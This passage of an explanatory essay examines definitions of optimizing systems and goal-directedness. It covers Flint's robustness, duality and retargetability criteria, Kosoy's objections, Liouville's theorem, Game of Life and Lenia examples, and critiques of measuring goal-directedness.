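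People could change their mixtures continuously, either at once or slowly, taking 10 seconds to go from one corner of the triangle to another. In other treatments they chose only once every nine seconds. Cycles were clearest with slow changes, and they turned in the predicted direction in all three games. The average choices were:

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium, all games | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.500 | 48 |
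| Predicted cycle, unstable game | 0.242 | 0.310 | 0.449 | 51.1 |
| Observed, slow changes | 0.228 | 0.281 | 0.491 | 49.08 |
| Observed, instant changes | 0.247 | 0.318 | 0.435 | 49.82 |
| Predicted cycle, reversed game | 0.310 | 0.242 | 0.449 | 51.1 |
| Observed, slow changes | 0.303 | 0.240 | 0.457 | 48.81 |
| Observed, stable game, slow changes | 0.236 | 0.265 | 0.500 | 48.03 |

Cason and colleagues conclude that the average over the predicted cycle describes play in unstable games better than the equilibrium does. This held in four of the five unstable treatments. In the fifth, the unstable game with slow changes, average play was slightly closer to the equilibrium even though the cycles were clear. The observed cycles were also smaller than predicted, as expected if people choose their best replies imprecisely.

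The most surprising result was that cycles persisted in the stable game, though they were smaller and usually shrank from the first period to the last. In the continuous treatments, play was still typically about 0.10 away from the equilibrium in later periods. Cason and colleagues suggest that people may adjust in steps that are too large, which can keep a cycle going even around an equilibrium that would attract play if adjustment were continuous.

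When people chose only once every nine seconds, the team found no significant cycles in the stable game. Wang, Zhu and Xu (2013) dispute this in *A Comment on "Cycles and Instability in a Rock-Paper-Scissors Population Game"*. The original team had counted how often play crossed a single line running from the equilibrium to the triangle's edge. Wang and colleagues say this method contained two mathematical mistakes. After correcting them and trying lines across the whole triangle, they found significant cycles in all the treatments with simultaneous choices.

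## The 2020 definition and what it adds to having an attractor

Two players who circle an equilibrium forever don't form an optimizing system, because they never settle into a small set of states. Systems that do settle are harder to classify. Besides convergence, Flint's definition requires that the tendency to converge survive perturbations and that the target be small relative to the basin. Critics have called the perturbation requirement redundant, and whether the target is small enough depends on how one measures size.

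### Robustness, duality and retargetability

*The ground of optimization* grades optimizing systems by duality and retargetability as well as robustness. *Duality* is the extent to which the part that does the optimizing can be separated from the part it acts on. A robot moving a vase has high duality, while a tree has none because no part of it grows the rest. *Retargetability* is the extent to which a microscopic change can give the system a different target and leave it just as robust. Changing a few memory cells can retarget the robot, but no microscopic change will make a ball roll to a different part of a valley. The tree is in between, because retargeting it would require changing the genetic code in all its cells at once.

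Flint compares a ball in a valley with the same ball accompanied by a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom. If someone builds a barrier across the slope, the ball alone stops there, but the robot can lift it over. The robot also makes the system fragile in new ways. Flipping one critical bit may disable the robot, and reversing a sign in its code may make it carry the ball to the highest point instead. Flint concludes that optimization is a matter of degree and that the ball alone is a weak case.

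### The perturbation clause

In a review of *The ground of optimization*, Vanessa Kosoy argues that "despite perturbations" adds nothing to the definition. If a perturbation leaves the state inside the basin, the system will by definition still reach the target. Without the phrase, Kosoy says, Flint's definition is the ordinary definition of an attractor.

This is correct for single pushes, as it was for Nagel's persistence, and for any finite series of pushes. But the argument doesn't cover disturbances that never stop. For example, x′ = −x and x′ = −arctan x have the same attractor and the same basin, but only the first is input-to-state stable. Having an attractor also doesn't determine how large a change in its dynamics the system can withstand. The clause therefore adds something if it specifies which disturbances the system must withstand and how large they can be, but Flint's definition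 specifies neither.

The clause also matters for computer programs, which can have a large basin and still fail if disturbed while running. A commenter on the essay asked about a program that finds a minimum by formula, in one pass. Such a program gives the right answer whatever its registers contained at the start, so in one sense it has a huge set of successful starting states. Flint replied that it can't recover from errors introduced partway through. If someone flips a bit during Gaussian elimination, a one-pass method for solving linear equations, the error stays and grows, whereas an iterative method drives the error back towards zero. Flint conceded that people ordinarily call both kinds of method optimization, but said that the error-correcting kind was the one of interest.

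Kosoy's argument is consistent with this example, because the flipped bit moves the program outside its basin. In a continuous system with an asymptotically stable target, any state in the basin can be perturbed slightly without leaving it. A program's states are discrete, so a definition has to require this tolerance explicitly.

### Parameters as part of the state

A defender of Kosoy's view could reply that changes to the dynamics are also perturbations of the state. Flint's state includes the memory cells that hold a robot's code, so altering the code perturbs the state. A steady wind also has to come from something inside the system, such as a fan with a battery. The perturbation clause would then be redundant.

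The cost is that the target is often no longer an attractor. Let the square-root program store the number whose root it wants as a variable a, so that each pass replaces

x with x(1 − 0.004(x² − a)), and a with a.

The intended target is x = √2 with a = 2. If someone overwrites x, it recovers. If someone changes a to 2.01, x settles at about 1.4177 and stays there, because nothing restores a. The joint target is therefore *neutrally stable*, meaning Lyapunov stable but not asymptotically stable. Its basin contains only states with a = 2, which form a line of zero area in the plane of x and a.

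Neutral stability offers much less protection against persistent disturbances. If a faulty memory cell subtracts one millionth from a on every pass, a falls from 2 to 1 in a million passes, and the estimate also falls to 1. Subtracting the same amount from x on every pass would shift the estimate by only about 0.00006.

One could widen the target to every state where x = √a. This curve attracts nearby states, but the goal becomes finding the square root of whatever number is in memory. Changing a from 2 to 3 would then count as a harmless perturbation, even though the program now calculates √3. Under the original goal of calculating √2, the same change shows that the program is retargetable but not robust.

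Self-repairing memory avoids this difficulty. Suppose the program keeps three copies of the variable a and, on each pass, resets all of them to any value that at least two share. Overwriting one copy then has no lasting effect, but overwriting two with the same new value changes the goal. Each possible goal now has its own basin. A tree is closer to this design than to the single variable, since damage to the DNA in one cell hardly affects the tree's growth. In the comments, Flint suggested that highly robust AI systems would need a core that returns to a stable configuration after a disturbance.

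So if the state includes everything, the clause is redundant, but most machines have neutrally stable targets whose basins have zero volume. If the state includes only the variables that recover, the machines have proper attractors, and the clause has to cover changes to everything left out.

### The size of the target

Many attractors are small whether or not the definition requires it. The dynamics of the damped pendulum shrink regions of starting states, as do those of the Lorenz system. With friction c = 0.1, a region of the pendulum's states shrinks to about 1/22,000 of its area in 100 units of time. The dynamics carry a bounded attractor exactly onto itself, so its area can't shrink, and any bounded attractor of the pendulum must therefore have zero area. If the attractor is asymptotically stable, its basin has positive volume, so the ratio of target to basin is exactly zero.

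For such systems the size clause excludes nothing. It can't grade them either, because every attractor of zero volume gets the same score. Allowing a tolerance around the target gives a positive ratio, but its value depends on the scale used to record the estimate. If any estimate within 0.01 of √2 is good enough, the target fills about 0.13 per cent of the part of the basin between 0 and 15.87. On a logarithmic scale, the same part of the basin extends to minus infinity, so the target's share of it is zero.

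The choice of measure can even turn a small target into a large one. Suppose a box holds 1,000 gas molecules and the target is a roughly even split, with 450 to 550 of them in the left half. That range covers about a tenth of the 1,001 possible counts, but it includes about 99.9 per cent of the ways to distribute the molecules between the two halves.

A commenter raised the same problem with a metal bar whose temperature evens out. The target is a single state if we count temperature profiles, because all the others evolve toward the uniform one, but it includes almost all states if we count arrangements of atoms, because almost all of them look uniform. Flint counts arrangements when discussing the universe as a whole, and so concludes that its approach to maximum disorder is at best an extremely weak case of optimization.

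The size clause mainly excludes cases where the target is equal to its basin. Daniel Filan had pointed out that some definitions would absurdly count a bottle cap as an optimizer, because it keeps water molecules in the small space inside a bottle. Flint's definition excludes the bottle cap because the molecules start in the target and stay there, and a molecule placed outside doesn't go back in. It excludes the chess-keeping AI for the same reason.

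Another reader objected that Flint had chosen the bottle's basin arbitrarily. If a bottle in a sealed room had a cap that let water molecules in but not out, all the water would eventually collect in the bottle, so the system would have a large basin. Someone who watched only a full bottle could not tell this cap from an ordinary one. The usual definition of a basin answers the objection because it leaves no choice about what the basin is, and it gives the two caps different basins.

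A harder objection is that adding dummy variables to the state space can make any system with an attractor seem to be an arbitrarily powerful optimizer. Suppose a rule resets all the dummy variables to zero at every step. Each variable with two values then doubles the number of states in the basin and leaves the target the same size, so twenty of them make the target about a million times smaller relative to the basin. The commenter who raised this objection also gave a less artificial example, in which a program that keeps setting a variable to zero "optimizes" more strongly if the variable has more digits. Choosing the simplest state space might help, but observers could still disagree about which one is simplest.

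### Liouville's theorem

A closed physical system can't reset its variables so freely. In classical mechanics, its positions q and momenta p obey

q′ = ∂H/∂p, p′ = −∂H/∂q,

where H is the energy. The growth rate of a small volume is the sum, over all pairs of q and p, of ∂²H/∂q∂p − ∂²H/∂p∂q, which is zero. This is *Liouville's theorem*: as a region of states moves and changes shape, its volume stays the same.

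Liouville's theorem rules out the attractors that most of stability theory is about. Suppose a closed and bounded set A were asymptotically stable, and take a slightly larger region N inside its basin. The flow would squeeze N toward A, so the volume of N would fall to that of A, contradicting the theorem. The damped pendulum has an attractor only because its equations leave out the air and the bearings, which absorb its energy as heat.

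This is awkward for Flint's definition, which requires an optimizing system to be physically closed. Flint discusses a related problem, that a crew building a house in a sealed chamber will eventually run out of power and decay into a uniform gas. To fix this, Flint suggests either assuming an outside source of power or requiring the system to approach its target only up to some time T.

A time limit deals with the decay but not with the size of the target. For any time T and any target set, running the target's states backwards for a time T gives the starting states that will be in the target at time T. Running time backwards also preserves volume, so these starting states fill exactly as much volume as the target does. A larger volume of starting states could pass through a small target at different times, but they couldn't all be in it at once. A commenter made a similar point about a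 mushroom growing from spores in a closed container, where the number of ways to arrange the atoms goes up, not down, as the mushroom grows.

The better repair is to measure the target in only some of the variables. The map

x → x/2, y → 2y

preserves area, because it shrinks every region in one direction as much as it stretches it in the other. Yet x on its own converges to zero from every start. If x describes the bricks in a building site and y describes the heat, the bricks can converge on a house while the complete state has no attractor. In Daniel C's *Algorithmic thermodynamics and three types of optimization* (2025), the same reasoning leads to the conclusion that optimization can reduce the uncertainty about a subsystem but never about the whole.

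Daniel C lists three ways for an agent to do this. It can release waste heat into its surroundings. It can move the uncertainty into its own memory, as in James Clerk Maxwell's thought experiment about a demon that sorts gas molecules with a small door. Or it can use information it already has about the subsystem.

Single bits can illustrate the last two. Suppose the subsystem is a bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the agent's memory is a bit set to 0. After a swap, the subsystem is 0 and the memory holds the unknown value. The swap is reversible, and the total uncertainty is still one bit. Now suppose the memory instead starts with a copy of the subsystem's bit. Flipping the subsystem whenever the memory holds 1 always sets the subsystem to 0 and leaves the memory unchanged. This step is also reversible.

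To let molecules in but never out without a power supply, the one-way bottle cap would have to work like the demon, and it would need somewhere to store a record of where each molecule had been. The same limit applies to the dummy variables. In a closed system, resetting them to zero would transfer their old values to something else, so adding them would achieve nothing in the complete state space. They become a problem again when the description leaves out part of the system, as the repair requires.

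### Graded goals and learning

A target set divides states into successes and failures. Kosoy thinks a *utility function*, which gives every state a score, suits agents better. Other commenters agreed, and one gave the example of wanting to travel as fast as possible. A higher speed would always be better, so there is no set of target states to settle in.

Flint describes a similar case, in which a person working to make money is part of an optimizing system. Because a bank balance has no upper limit, as Flint notes, such a system strictly has no attractor.

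Flint replied to the traveller example that a score makes the definition too easy to satisfy, because one can always find some ordering of states that the system climbs. One could require the ordering to be simple, but Flint thought this "quite dicey" and wanted to keep the idea of a system that returns to its course after being disturbed. The commenter answered that a rock in a box climbs no ordering except a constant one. Flint then moved towards accepting scores, as long as the definition also included a degree of optimization that was zero for a constant score and close to zero for a nearly flat one. Nobody in the exchange supplied such a measure.

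The converse theorems support Flint's worry because they show that every asymptotically stable target has many such orderings. But the unbounded examples don't strictly need a score. If the traveller's speed v follows v′ = 1, then for every k the system eventually reaches the set of states where v ≥ k, stays there, and returns if pushed out. A nested family of target sets, one for each k, describes the goal without specifying how much better one speed is than another.

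Kosoy mainly objects that the definition omits learning. In Kosoy's view, an agent must be able to steer a whole class of possible worlds towards its goal without knowing in advance which one it is in. Kosoy argues that without this requirement, the risks of optimization would include pandemics and runaway global warming, which need very different remedies from the risks of AI.

Part of this requirement fits into the language of attractors. Let x be an error that a controller tries to remove, and let θ be a steady push of unknown strength. A controller that responds only to the present error, with x′ = θ − 2x, leaves an error of θ/2. If it also keeps a running total z of past errors, with

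x′ = θ − 2x − z, z′ = x,

then for every θ the error goes to zero and z settles at θ. The controller ends up with a correct record of something it wasn't told. Engineers have used this kind of control for a long time, and few people would call it an agent, so the class of possible worlds would have to be much richer than a single unknown number. How rich is again a question of size.

In Flint's account, some optimizing systems, such as the tree, are not agents. When a commenter asked whether adding a black hole to a galaxy creates an optimizing system, Flint agreed that it does, and added that the definition was therefore not yet a good account of agency. Flint also liked another reader's proposal for measuring how general an AI's intelligence is. Under this proposal, an object solves a task if adding it to an environment makes the whole an optimizing system for that task, and its intelligence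 is more general if it can solve more tasks and more varied ones.

### The Game of Life

*Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life* (Krakovna and Kumar, 2021) defines Flint's measures exactly in a very simple world, John Conway's Game of Life. This world is an infinite grid of cells, each live or dead. At each step, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are live, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are.

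Krakovna and Kumar represent a possible agent as a finite pattern p of live cells and its environment as a *context* c, and write c(p) for the board with p placed in c. A target P is a set of boards. The pattern p is *robust* for P within a set of contexts C if

for every c in C, the run that starts from c(p) reaches P.

The basin is the largest set C for which this holds. A pattern is *retargetable* for a collection of targets if there is a fixed set of contexts in which, for each target, a small change to the pattern makes it robust for that target.

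Their best example of an optimizing system is an *eater*, a stationary pattern that can absorb *gliders*, small patterns that travel across the grid. If the only other things on the board are gliders heading for the eater, eventually only the eater remains. A glider by itself resembles Flint's satellite, because a collision can change its direction and it doesn't return to the old one. A *block*, four live cells in a square, resembles the bottle cap. It stays as it is if nothing touches it, but adding cells beside it usually destroys it.

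The definitions treat a later disturbance as part of the initial context, such as a glider that will hit the pattern after a hundred steps, so they have no separate perturbation clause. This builds Kosoy's argument into the definitions, and the strength of the requirement depends entirely on the choice of C. Krakovna and Kumar also suspect a conflict between robustness and retargetability. A pattern that works as a general-purpose computer can pursue a new target if its input changes, so it isn't robust to contexts that change its input. The variable a in the square-root program causes the same conflict.

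They didn't settle how to measure the size of C or P. Candidates include the number of boards in a set, the number of live cells, and the length of the shortest program that describes the set.

At first they also counted the empty board as an optimizing system, since one or two live cells placed on it die out and leave it empty again. They withdrew this after noticing that the same reasoning would make every finite pattern an optimizing system. Any finite pattern has empty space around it, and one or two live cells placed far enough away die out there too.

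Like the dummy variables, the empty space adds states to the basin that have nothing to do with the pattern. This is possible because the Game of Life isn't reversible. Many different boards lead to the same next board, so nothing like Liouville's theorem applies. If we counted only disturbances that reach the pattern, we would distinguish the eater, which recovers from gliders that hit it, from the block. But we would then have to decide where the pattern ends, which Flint hoped to avoid by describing whole systems.

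### Far from equilibrium

*The Meaning and Origin of Goal-Directedness* (Heylighen, 2022) reaches a definition close to Flint's from another tradition. The paper reviews earlier criteria for goal-directedness, such as plasticity, persistence, negative feedback and *equifinality* (reaching the same end from different starting points). It argues that all of them follow if a goal is an attractor far from thermodynamic equilibrium. On this account, goal-directedness requires neither backward causation nor conscious intention.

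The added condition concerns energy. A ball stays at rest in a bowl without a supply of energy, but a living body needs one. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Attractors*, an online reference entry on cybernetics, applies the word "attractor" to thermodynamic equilibrium and to a pendulum that comes to rest, so the general notion doesn't exclude states that need no energy supply. Heylighen excludes them by a separate rule, as Nagel tried to do with independent variables.

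This rule can't be derived from the paths alone, because the equations needn't mention energy. For example, x′ = −x can describe a weight on a spring in thick oil or a motor that uses a battery to return a dial to zero. Heylighen's condition adds information about what the system is made of. It also conflicts with Flint's closed systems, since a system can stay far from equilibrium indefinitely only if energy flows through it. Of Flint's two repairs for the sealed chamber, only the outside power source fits Heylighen's account.

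In May 2026, *Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent* (Cool, Hartl and colleagues, 2026) challenged the energy condition using simulations in Lenia, a relative of the Game of Life in which cells take any value between 0 and 1 and respond to a wide neighbourhood. Some patterns in Lenia keep their shape as they glide across the grid. The team tested four of them on grids with blacked-out regions, from which cells receive no information. A cell near such a region bases its next value on the rest of its neighbourhood.

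They placed each pattern at the centre of ten different environments, started it in each of 360 directions, and ran it for up to 2,000 steps. Three of the four patterns tended to turn away from the blacked-out regions or move along their edges, though nobody had designed them to. The fourth disintegrated when it met one. The team calls the turning "agnosiophobia", meaning fear of the unknown, but attributes it to the dynamics that maintain a pattern's shape and not to any representation of danger.

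To find the cause, they blacked out a three-by-three square of cells at each point of each pattern, one point at a time. A square on the right side generally turned the pattern left, and one on the left side turned it right. The places that produced the sharpest turns lay next to places where the square destroyed the pattern or changed it permanently. The pattern made large turns only after it had been badly distorted and had taken a long time to recover, which suggests that it had come close to the edge of its basin.

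Cool and colleagues describe each pattern as an attractor that contains many states, one for every position and heading. After a disturbance, the pattern recovers its shape but not its heading, so the attractor is neutrally stable with respect to heading. A variable that didn't recover was a weakness in the square-root program, but here it allows the pattern to survive by regaining its shape on a new course. The fourth pattern could also change heading, but disturbances at its front edge destroyed it before it had time to turn.

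Lenia has no energy variable, so Heylighen's condition would exclude these patterns even though they meet many of the older criteria. Cool and colleagues propose dropping the condition and grading all systems, including the ball in the bowl, by features of their attractors and basins. They leave open whether this would work.

The features the team identifies don't obviously separate the patterns from passive objects. A ball in a long, level gutter also has a free variable, its position along the gutter. After a diagonal push, the ball returns to the bottom of the gutter but at a different point along it. The three patterns differ from the ball in that their turn usually takes them away from what disturbed them. The study documents this for one type of disturbance and four patterns, and the team can't yet predict from the rules alone which patterns will do it.

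### Accepting the simple cases

The other option is to count the ball as an optimizer. *Defining optimization* says that Dovetail tends to "bite this bullet" and count attractors as optimizers, while reserving "agents" for the more interesting class. It also says that optimization can only be temporary in an *ergodic* system, where every path eventually spreads over the whole state space. This agrees with Flint's time limit.

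Counting simple attractors as optimizing systems is consistent and avoids the need to find a workable exclusion. But it means the term "optimizing system" can't be used to pick out the systems that pursue goals in a surprising or dangerous way, which is what many people wanted it for. Identifying those systems depends instead on the definition of an agent.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that anyone can measure goal-directedness objectively. They criticize measures that call a system goal-directed if the hypothesis that it maximizes some utility predicts its behaviour well. In one of their examples, a mouse moving in a grid with a black hole ends up in the hole whatever it does, so the measure can't distinguish random movement from skilful pursuit of the hole.

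Under Flint's definition, the mouse and the black hole together clearly form an optimizing system. Flint declines to say which part is responsible, but one can test this by replacing the mouse with a stone and seeing whether the outcome changes.

Their other main objection also applies to attractors. Someone who wins a tennis match by a wide margin may have wanted to win, or to win by that margin, and the result fits both goals. Similarly, a system that converges to a set of states also converges to every larger set that contains it. Stability theory can often identify the smallest such set, but that set may be far more specific than any goal. A mouse that always eats the cheese in the left corner of its cage has a very small attractor, but it may only want cheese, wherever it is. Moving the cheese would help to show whether the corner matters. Rajcic and Søgaard would answer that one can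 always describe the goal in finer detail, for instance by asking whether any cheese will do. They conclude that a measure of goal-directedness shows only how well a chosen model fits the system.
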